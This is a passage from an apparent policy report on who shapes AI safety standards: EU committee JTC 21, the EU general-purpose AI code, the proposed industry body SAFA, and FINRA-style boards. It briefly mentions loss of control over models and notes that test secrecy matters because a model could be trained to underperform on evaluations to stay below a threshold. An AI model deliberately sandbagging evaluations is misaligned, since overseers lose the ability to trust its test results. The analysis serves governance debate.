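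Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national body has agreed, so they can't vote as their employer would like, but they probably helped form that position. One expert, who asked not to be named, described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. The 2022 reform took votes away from individual companies, but a company with offices in several countries can still promote its views through its employees in each one.

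### How many outsiders take part

JTC 21 does not publish a list of members, so Corporate Europe Observatory built one for its January 2025 investigation, mostly from LinkedIn profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 16 per cent came from universities and think tanks, and 9 per cent from civil society. People who list committee work on LinkedIn may differ from those who don't, though the investigators saw no reason to expect a bias.

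The committee's secretariat did not answer a request for the actual membership list. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission put the membership at more than 200 experts and acknowledged that industry was still the majority, which it called a "functional feature" of highly technical standards.

A year later, however, the Commission cited a survey to the Ombudsman in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The survey of JTC 21 participants was launched in March 2025, and CEN and CENELEC keep the results on an internal platform.

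The two counts may not conflict. Corporations employed only 38 per cent of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found. If the survey counted self-employed consultants as independents, the same committee could be mostly industry in one count and mostly non-industry in the other. The disagreement would then be about whom consultants represent, which can't be settled from either count because consultants don't have to declare their clients publicly.

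Estimates of the committee's size have also grown. Hennessy and Mügge cite a 2025 figure of over 1,000 experts, the largest membership of any CEN-CENELEC technical committee. That is five times the Commission's figure from the same year, which suggests the two figures measure different things. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen.

Far fewer people draft the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed its work and at most five wrote standards. In a group that small, one well-prepared ANEC expert could have a lot of influence.

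### What the inclusiveness group changed

For a paper published in March 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed people about civil society's role in AI standards. They described an opaque process that required more time and technical knowledge than most campaign groups had. ETUC and SBS had already begun to address these problems by initiating a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness, which was set up in January 2023. An ETUC representative has chaired it ever since, and ANEC later supplied a co-chair.

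The group meets monthly. It ran the survey of participants and has produced a public newsletter on the committee's work, which had about 500 subscribers by the time of the Commission's reply. These activities help outsiders who want to know when a draft will be open for comment, but they don't give anyone more influence over the draft. By late 2025 the group was still presenting proposals for making the committee more inclusive.

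Interviews by Corporate Europe Observatory suggest that the older barriers remained at the end of 2024. An expert from a non-profit organisation said it took nine months to get access to documents. Giorgi said that combining everyone's feedback while attending the meetings was a full-time job.

EU grants pay for part of that work. The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, to cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission's own evaluation found that EU money covered most of the Annex III organisations' costs, which is more help than Codex gives its observers. Even so, the evaluation found that the organisations struggled with the length and cost of the process.

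Annex III organisations have less access to the international standards that European ones often draw on. They have no automatic right to a place on the joint AI committee of the global bodies ISO and IEC, and some ISO and IEC committees have rejected requests from ETUC, ECOS and SBS. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to ISO-IEC ones. An ETUC expert may therefore join the discussion of a clause only after companies have spent two years on it at ISO and IEC.

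The Commission says that clearly more experts in law and fundamental rights take part in JTC 21 than in work on other product-safety laws. The inclusiveness group or the grants may explain some of the difference, but AI would probably have attracted more rights groups than lifts or toys anyway. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, agreed that participation was higher but asked whether it would have an impact.

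### Tracing clauses through confidential drafts

Dornier's question is hard to answer from outside. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies taking part, and participants promise not to reveal who said what. Anyone may ask to read a draft once it reaches the enquiry, but the earlier versions and the comments that changed them are still not public. At the ILO, researchers can compare a union's reply to a questionnaire with the next draft, but for JTC 21 no public record shows which clauses ANEC or ETUC proposed and whether they were kept.

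Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. The Commission replied that a draft is not part of EU law until the Official Journal refers to it, and that releasing the preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. In November 2026 the Ombudsman found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways it could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

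Enough has come out about three subjects to show what changed, though rarely who changed it.

**Quality management.** An anonymous expert who worked on both committees said that large US technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited it. The main problem was that the standard covers risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's definition of risk, a company could have weighed harm to applicants against its own profits.

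Experts in JTC 21 objected, and the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for this part of the act. After a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year, the committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. In October 2025 the working group agreed unanimously on a separate European text, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

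It is unclear whether the seats made the difference. The same expert said that nobody challenged the definition of risk at the international level until people saw it in the European setting. The definition passed in the international committee, which had no guaranteed places for unions and consumers, and failed in JTC 21, which did. But JTC 21 also had a law to satisfy and Commission officials present, and either could have been enough. The unanimous vote doesn't settle the question, since ANEC's experts may have agreed either because they got what they wanted or because they expected nothing better.

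**Risk management.** By December 2025 the same working group was finishing a review of more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the draft risk management standard. ETUC reported that, to save time, the group had set aside earlier contributions to a catalogue of risks, which it planned to take up as a separate project in 2026. A company could use such a catalogue to check for harms its own engineers had not thought of.

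A Luxembourg government list of JTC 21's work, published by Portail Qualité, now includes a technical report with a checklist for managing AI risks. If this is the catalogue under a new name, it has lost legal weight, because a technical report contains information, not requirements. The change would resemble the ILO's decision to move protections for platform workers out of the Convention and into a Recommendation. The public sources do not name who contributed the original material, so any such change can't be counted as a loss for unions or consumer groups in particular.

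**Bias.** As described in late 2025, the planned standard would cover ways to measure and treat bias, including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Rejected applicants have no part in writing that specification. If the maker of the hiring software wrote one that tolerates a gap of two percentage points, it could say that the gap is not unwanted. A stricter reading is possible, because the word "including" allows for other kinds of bias and the description also refers to the AI Act.

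ANEC has published a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect fundamental rights, which it presented at a webinar in October 2025. Once there is a public draft of the bias standard, comparing it with the checklist would give the first reasonable test of how much of what consumers' representatives wanted was included. The comparison wouldn't show whether they were responsible for its inclusion.

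### Six late drafts go to a small group

In October 2025 the CEN and CENELEC technical boards, which supervise all the committees, told JTC 21 to hand its six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish each text and send it to the responsible working group "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The aim was to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

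This weakened the seats in the working groups, where they were most useful. Annex III organisations have no vote, so their influence depends on the working groups needing broad agreement before a text can move on. An ANEC expert who objects to a sentence can delay it until somebody answers the objection. Once the working group can only comment, the small group can note the objection and continue.

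The boards also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without the usual final vote if the national bodies approved it at the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC would then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If ANEC noticed a loophole during the enquiry, companies could still rely on the flawed text and have the law's protection until a revision came out.

The seated groups' views on this are less clear than they should be. CEN-CENELEC said it had taken the decision "in consultation with" the Annex III organisations, which doesn't mean that they agreed. The newsletter, for which ETUC provides the secretariat, reported that "some experts" in the working groups, whom it did not name, were concerned and that the committee's chair had drawn up a plan that took their concerns into account. The newsletter is a poor guide to ETUC's own view, because the inclusiveness group reviews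 its contents and it isn't presented as the view of any of the organisations.

Because of the delay, the Commission proposed in November 2025 that the rules on high-risk systems should apply only once standards and other support were available, which meant a slow committee would also have postponed the law. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory had suspected that large technology companies were slowing JTC 21 down on purpose, to keep the work at the international level. The Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. The EU amended the act in 2026, and it will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

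So far one standard, the quality management text, has completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286 in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It seems to have had a normal final vote, since CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows that a vote on formal approval closed in June.

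The others are well behind. The drafts on risk management and logging (the automatic records an AI system keeps of its own operation) went to enquiry in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives May 2027 as the expected publication date for the logging standard. Luxembourg's list shows 35 JTC 21 documents in development and 18 published, but several of the published ones are technical reports. It is therefore too early to judge from the final texts whether the small group produced weaker standards than the working groups would have.

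### How far the Commission steered the text

The Commission has no vote in JTC 21 either, but it can refuse to give a finished standard legal force. To study how it uses that power, Hennessy and Mügge examined more than fifty documents and held ten off-the-record interviews with policymakers, standard setters and others between October 2024 and March 2025. They conclude that the Commission has intervened far more than usual because it handed rules about fundamental rights to private bodies and then found that it could not stay out of the process.

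In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Later that year the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft and listed the improvements it needed to become a harmonised standard. The drafting team then began a comprehensive rewrite. No public document shows ANEC or ETUC having a comparable effect on a text.

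The Commission also decided to assess the AI standards itself. It normally relies on outside consultants, and for earlier standards it used EY, which has industry clients and people on JTC 21. In November 2025 the Commission said it would make these assessments before the public enquiry, so working groups now learn of its objections in time to act on them.

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers and are supposed to explain the law without drafting anything. Hennessy and Mügge heard from two members of JTC 21 that officials had weighed in when drafts departed from the act. The researchers treat this cautiously because so few people could confirm it. They are also cautious about the October 2025 decision, which they would regard as exceptional interference if Commission pressure caused it. The Commission publicly supported the decision, but that doesn't show it had demanded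 it.

The act also puts pressure on companies by letting the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards prove inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short. Companies that dislike a demanding standard therefore have to consider what officials might write without them, much as participants in US negotiated rulemaking had to consider what the Environmental Protection Agency would do alone.

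The public evidence may give the Commission too much credit. The Commission publishes accounts of its own interventions, while an ANEC expert who improves a sentence in a working group can't disclose it. The Annex III organisations can also influence the Commission before the committee starts work, because the Commission consults them on each request for standards. Its request on AI also required CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they had enabled affected groups to take part. Unions and consumer groups may have contributed to the objections that officials later raised.

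Even so, this resembles Codex, where consumer groups won only when the EU backed them. An alliance with the Commission also has limits. The Commission shared the critics' view of ISO/IEC 42001, but it wanted the standards quickly, and a union that needs three weeks to consult a lawyer about a clause may want a slower process. On transparency, the Commission sided with the standards bodies. It refused to apply its own conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21 because they would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

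### The code for the most capable models

JTC 21's standards cover high-risk uses, such as hiring, and not frontier models as such. For general-purpose models, the AI Act relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, with extra commitments for models capable enough to pose "systemic risk". Unlike JTC 21, the code's drafting process had no guaranteed seats for consumers or workers and no national votes. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the work and write the text, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

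Almost anyone could take part in some way. The Commission received 430 submissions, and nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed an interest. But model developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend. Writing after the first draft, Corporate Europe Observatory expected the developers to fill in most of the content in those workshops.

Such meetings can be useful because developers know how their models are tested and may not discuss it in front of a thousand people. But nobody else present can challenge a claim that a test is impossible or too expensive. In JTC 21, a consumer expert at least hears what Microsoft's expert tells the working group.

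The list of systemic risks narrowed during drafting. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The third, in March 2025, required developers to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights to a list of risks for developers to consider. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, left the process in protest. The final version, in July 2025, kept the four required risks, though it also requires developers to look for other systemic risks.

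Developers had reason to welcome a shorter list, but the change doesn't show that they caused it. Many AI safety researchers were most worried about the same four risks, while rights groups wanted discrimination to stay on the compulsory list. Civil society was therefore divided, and some of its members may have been content with the result.

The final code went further than the act on outside evaluation. The act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk but doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The code also requires testing by qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already passed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

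The second exception could be important, because few organisations outside the large laboratories have the skills to test, for example, whether a frontier model can help make a biological weapon. The requirement survived even though developers had better access to the process than anyone else, probably because the chairs, who did not work for the developers, controlled the wording. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused.

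## Which representation design would shape frontier AI safety standards?

SAFA may have nobody like the independent chairs who wrote Europe's code. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would found it, and under their current plan no government agency could reject its standards.

### What the three companies are planning

SAFA would set rules for model tests, incident reports and auditors, and turn AI labs' voluntary safety promises into specific practices, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The working group is still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but 李 reports that some members of the group doubt it has the resources to keep up. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months,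 and Collins's *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026) reported that nobody had given a reason.

The companies first wanted a partnership with the government. The White House drafted an executive order to create one, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against the companies' own standards body, according to Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved, so the lack of oversight doesn't show that the companies set out to avoid it. But it is unclear what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules, since Stan reports that the plan does not yet specify any enforcement powers.

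The companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm a16z who was then a White House AI adviser until June 2026, to be chief executive. Others under discussion for senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation. The working group had not contacted everyone on the list. None of these people is known mainly for representing workers or consumers.

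Demis Hassabis wrote that money for the US body he proposed in July would "likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times. Industry funding is reasonable because large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and expensive staff. But unless the founders commit the money years in advance, a company that dislikes a test result could threaten to stop paying.

SAFA would also set the criteria that decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open-source models would probably not be part of the first round, but could be included later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will make it harder for competitors to enter the market. The criteria would therefore affect competition as well as safety, which could divide the companies that vote on them.

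By early December the companies had not announced a launch, but the White House had become more active. Its AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026). SAFA is unlikely to be ready to certify those auditors in time. The administration also has an informal system for approving models before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that in October the administration had still not published the framework for this system, and that it was unclear which models the system covered. This makes it hard for consumer groups to comment on the rules.

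### What Congress might require instead

Congress has three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What developers would have to meet | Who would test |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |
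| MONITOR Act | Approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

Under the July version of FRONTIER, private organisations licensed by the government would judge whether the largest developers' own safety frameworks were adequate, and the Commerce Department would set the criteria for licences, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. A separate auditor would check that each company followed its framework. In an FAQ on an earlier draft, the sponsors argued that private verifiers are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ*, 2026). But if developers can choose their verifier, a strict one may lose customers.

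The government also needs enough staff to supervise the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticised the July bill for giving nearly all the work to a new under secretary without setting up a proper office. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

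All three proposals give the main decisions to officials or private verifiers rather than to representatives of workers or consumers. Many consumer groups seem to prefer this to a seat in an industry body. In a September 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups, including AI safety organisations, asked the Senate to make sure that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. SAFA might want to invite some of these groups, but if they accepted, they would lend their names to an arrangement they had asked Congress to replace.

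Companies are also trying to influence the legislation. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that this bill is much weaker than FRONTIER and might even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### The outside seats on FINRA's board

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which SAFA is modeled, already has many outsiders on its board. FINRA writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Federal law requires most firms that deal with the public to join, so they can't simply leave if they dislike a rule.

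The board has 22 seats: 11 for public governors, ten for industry governors and one for the chief executive. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker or dealer. The board appoints them from candidates its nominating committee recommends. Brokerage firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms, and the board appoints the other three. Investors don't elect any governors. Federal law requires at least one director to represent investors and the companies that issue securities, but no investor organisation has a right to choose that person.

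Outsiders outnumber the industry governors, but they hold only 11 of the board's 22 seats, so they need one more vote to pass anything that everyone else opposes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must send proposed rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. Most need the SEC's approval. Some take effect immediately, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules itself. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If Congress gave SAFA similar powers over companies, it would probably have to give a government agency power over SAFA as well.

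The outside seats go back to a scandal at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied 100 heavily traded stocks. Dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of these stocks they hardly ever used odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, instead of 12.5, so an investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares would lose at least $250 to it instead of $125.

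The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police the dealers properly, and made it fill at least half its board with people from outside the industry. Trading costs then fell sharply, but the outside seats may have contributed little. The NASD also agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement, and in 1997 the SEC introduced trading rules that let ordinary investors' orders compete with dealers' quotes.

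More recent evidence shows that outside governors don't guarantee strict rules. Brokers can ask arbitrators to delete customers' complaints from their public records. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) that brokers who got complaints deleted were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA proposed tighter rules in 2020 but withdrew them after questions from the SEC's staff, and the SEC approved a revised version in 2023. FINRA's board meets in private, so outsiders can't tell whether its public governors pushed for the change or delayed it.

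Lawyers for investors have complained that many public governors on FINRA's board come from careers in finance. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2015) that having so many outside seats had left FINRA accountable to neither the industry nor the public. Both criticisms could be correct, because a public governor can come from finance without having to answer to either group.

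FINRA therefore offers little evidence about what public seats achieve by themselves. The SEC's power over FINRA's rules is much better documented, and SAFA's current plan includes no equivalent power.

### Why frontier AI is a harder case

Anyone with a laboratory can buy a steak and test it for ractopamine. Outsiders can't test an AI model before its release unless the company lets them, and they may also need the company's help to get a reliable result. Suppose a model completes 20 per cent of a set of hacking tasks when outside testers run it, but 45 per cent with tools built by the company's engineers. If the threshold for further testing is 30 per cent, the outsiders will wrongly conclude that the model falls below it.

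Drug regulators also rely on evidence held by companies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks advisory committees to review manufacturers' data on their drugs, and many of these committees include a voting consumer representative and a non-voting industry representative. The votes are only advice, but Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA went against 22 per cent of them in 376 meetings between 2008 and 2015. This suggests that outsiders can work with evidence from a single company if the law makes the company hand it over, though it doesn't show that the consumer representatives changed anyone's mind. SAFA could demand data from its members, but it might have no way to get data from a company that left.

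Some AI test results are also dangerous to publish. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld their methods. A consumer representative might need such details to judge whether a model needed stricter testing, but could not share them with the people they represented, who would then have trouble telling whether the representative had done a good job. Test questions have to stay secret too, because a company that had them could train its model to do well on them, or badly if it wanted to stay below a threshold.

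Standards bodies have usually had years to deal with such questions. Most international standards are updated only every few years, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), and Convention 193 took five years. A threshold based on computing power can go out of date quickly. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If the operations needed to reach a given ability halved each year, then after three years developers could match a model at that threshold with 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover the new model. A threshold based on what models can do avoids this problem, but it depends on tests that the companies can influence.

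The people affected by frontier AI are also harder to identify. Workers who handle asbestos may have a union, and people who eat beef can join a consumer group. An AI system that helped someone release a dangerous virus could kill people who had never used AI and lived in countries with no say in US standards. No membership organisation represents them all. The 21 countries that joined the EU in September 2026 in calling for international oversight could represent some of them, but SAFA's plan gives foreign governments no known role.

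### Who could speak for the public?

Unions have long experience of negotiating with companies, and they could give employees of AI labs a safer way to report problems. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", but someone who still works at a lab and owns its shares may have more to lose by speaking out. However, relatively few lab employees belong to unions, which mostly represent workers in other industries. Those workers may care more about losing their jobs to AI than about how companies test models for biological weapons risks. A union that had to choose might accept a weaker testing rule in return for a promise on jobs.

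Consumer groups have more experience with product safety, and some test products themselves. But customers' wishes may conflict with the needs of the rest of the public. A customer may prefer a cheaper model this month to a better-tested one next month, while someone who doesn't use the model bears some of the risk of its early release without any of the benefit. Consumer groups would have to decide whether to represent only customers or everyone who might be harmed.

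Safety researchers are the most likely to notice that a test is too easy or that a company has chosen favourable conditions. They could also start immediately, whereas a consumer group might need a year to find and train an expert. But nobody elects them, and many have worked at the large labs or depend on those labs for access to models. Some may hope for a job there. Christiano's place on the board of OpenAI's foundation may help him understand the company, but he would not be an independent representative of the public. Researchers also have their own opinions about which dangers matter most, and rights groups disagreed with many of them over the European code. Researchers' expertise doesn't settle how much risk the public should accept.

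Randomly chosen citizens avoid some of these problems, because they have no organisation to protect and companies can't cultivate them years in advance. Ireland showed that ordinary people can deal with a difficult subject. In 2016 and 2017, 99 citizens chosen this way spent five weekends on abortion law, and 64 per cent voted to allow abortion regardless of the reason. In the 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters supported removing the constitutional ban.

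Random selection needs a large group to reflect public opinion reliably, though. Suppose 70 per cent of the public wants stricter testing and a standards board reserves three seats for random citizens. The chance that a majority of the three will oppose stricter testing is 22 per cent. With 99 citizens, the chance of a majority opposing it is close to zero. A large panel could set a general principle, such as how much risk to accept in return for earlier access to new medicines. It would be less suited to deciding every few months whether a particular test had become too easy, and it would depend heavily on who chose the experts who briefed it.

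### One decision under five designs

To see how the designs would differ, suppose a rule requires outside testing once a model can complete 50 per cent of the tasks in a set of simulated cyberattacks. Researchers then find that weaker models can do serious damage when thousands of copies work together, and propose lowering the threshold to 30 per cent.

Suppose this would require testing eight more models a year, and each test costs $2 million and delays release by a month. Three of the body's five member companies are large and already test their best models, so most of the extra cost would fall on the two smaller ones.

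| Design | Who can propose the change | Who can delay it | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way vote | Governments, companies or public representatives | Any group, by proposing amendments | Two-thirds of the votes, so no group alone | More than a third of the votes |
| Observers | Companies | Companies | A majority of companies | Three of the five companies |
| Board with outside seats like FINRA's | Any board member | A majority of the board | 12 of 22 members | 11 of 22 members |
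| Observers with funded experts and a right to a written reply | Companies or observers | Companies, and observers until they get a reply | A majority of companies | Three of the five companies |
| Government regulator | The regulator, though anyone may ask it to | The White House, or opponents who go to court | The regulator | The White House, Congress or the courts |

A three-way vote on the ILO's proportions could give governments ten votes and companies and public representatives five each. The change would need 14 of the 20 votes. If every company opposed it, the public representatives would need nine of the ten governments. If the three large companies supported it because it mainly affected their competitors, six governments would be enough. The public representatives might therefore win when companies disagreed, as workers do at the ILO when employers split.

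SAFA's current plan includes no governments to cast the deciding votes. With only five companies and five public representatives, a two-thirds rule would require seven votes, so each side would need at least two votes from the other and could block its proposals. The founders could give the deciding votes to another group, such as university scientists, but they would then also have to decide who chose the scientists.

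Observers would depend entirely on the companies, because only companies would vote. The three large companies could pass the change by themselves, and they might want to, since it would cost their smaller competitors more. If the large companies opposed it, observers would have no sympathetic governments to turn to, whereas at Codex they do. The Codex record may therefore overstate what observers could achieve in such a body.

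On a board like FINRA's, the 11 outsiders would need one more vote to pass the change, which a representative of one of the large companies might provide. If two of the outsiders had doubts, the rest would need three votes from the chief executive and the industry members. The ten industry members could block the change if the chief executive, whom the companies might have helped to choose, voted with them. Taking away the chief executive's vote would prevent this, because the 11 outsiders would then be a majority of the 21 voting members.

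The outsiders would still have to know enough to vote well. Board members who meet a few times a year depend on staff to tell them what a test result means, and the staff may depend on the companies. If a company's engineers say that a 30 per cent threshold would catch harmless models, somebody on the board has to be able to check. The method of appointment also matters, because outside members have a reason not to annoy companies that can quietly decline to reappoint them.

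Funded observers might be better informed than board members with a vote. Suppose they have $3 million a year to hire engineers, who can see confidential test results, and the body must publish a written reply to their proposals within 30 days and before it votes. The observers could still lose by five votes to none, but the companies would have to explain why they were ignoring evidence that weaker models were dangerous. The published reply could leave out details that might help an attacker.

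Britain has tried something similar in financial services. The Financial Services Consumer Panel has a legal right to advise the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a public regulator, which must consider its views and publish responses from time to time. The panel campaigned for years for a law requiring financial firms to take better care of their customers. In 2023 the FCA introduced a Consumer Duty that required firms to aim for good outcomes for customers but gave customers no new right to sue over breaches. Parliament had also ordered the FCA to consult on the idea, so the duty can't be attributed to the panel alone.

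Written replies would have less effect in a private body like SAFA than in a US agency. Agencies have to respond to significant comments because a court may otherwise overturn their rules, but SAFA could give every proposal the same generic answer. Its replies would have more effect if a regulator read them before deciding whether to accept SAFA's standards, or if auditors refused to work to a threshold that the companies could not justify.

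A government regulator could lower the threshold even if all five companies objected. Consumer groups would have no seats, but in the US they could ask for the change, comment on a draft and criticise the officials responsible. States could also go further, since none of the three federal proposals overrides stronger state laws. But the ordinary procedure can take years, and an AI model may be obsolete by then. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary use emergency orders almost immediately, although a secretary who opposed stricter testing could choose not to.

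The courts would probably be more useful to companies that think a threshold is too strict than to members of the public who think it is too loose. A company that has to pay $2 million for a test can easily show a judge how the rule harms it. People worried about a future catastrophe may be unable to sue, because federal courts require a concrete and imminent injury.

The comparison changes if companies want to raise the threshold, which they may well do as AI improves and more models pass any fixed level of capability. In the three-way vote, the five public representatives could block an increase with the help of two governments. On the board, the 11 outsiders could block it alone. Ordinary observers could not stop it, and funded observers could delay it by up to 30 days, which might be long enough to get one dangerous model tested before release.

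The power to block also depends on what happens when members can't agree. If the old threshold stays in force, a group that can block changes can prevent weaker testing. But models change quickly, so a standards body might make every threshold expire after six months unless members renew it. In the three-way vote, the five companies and two governments could then end the testing requirement by refusing to renew it.
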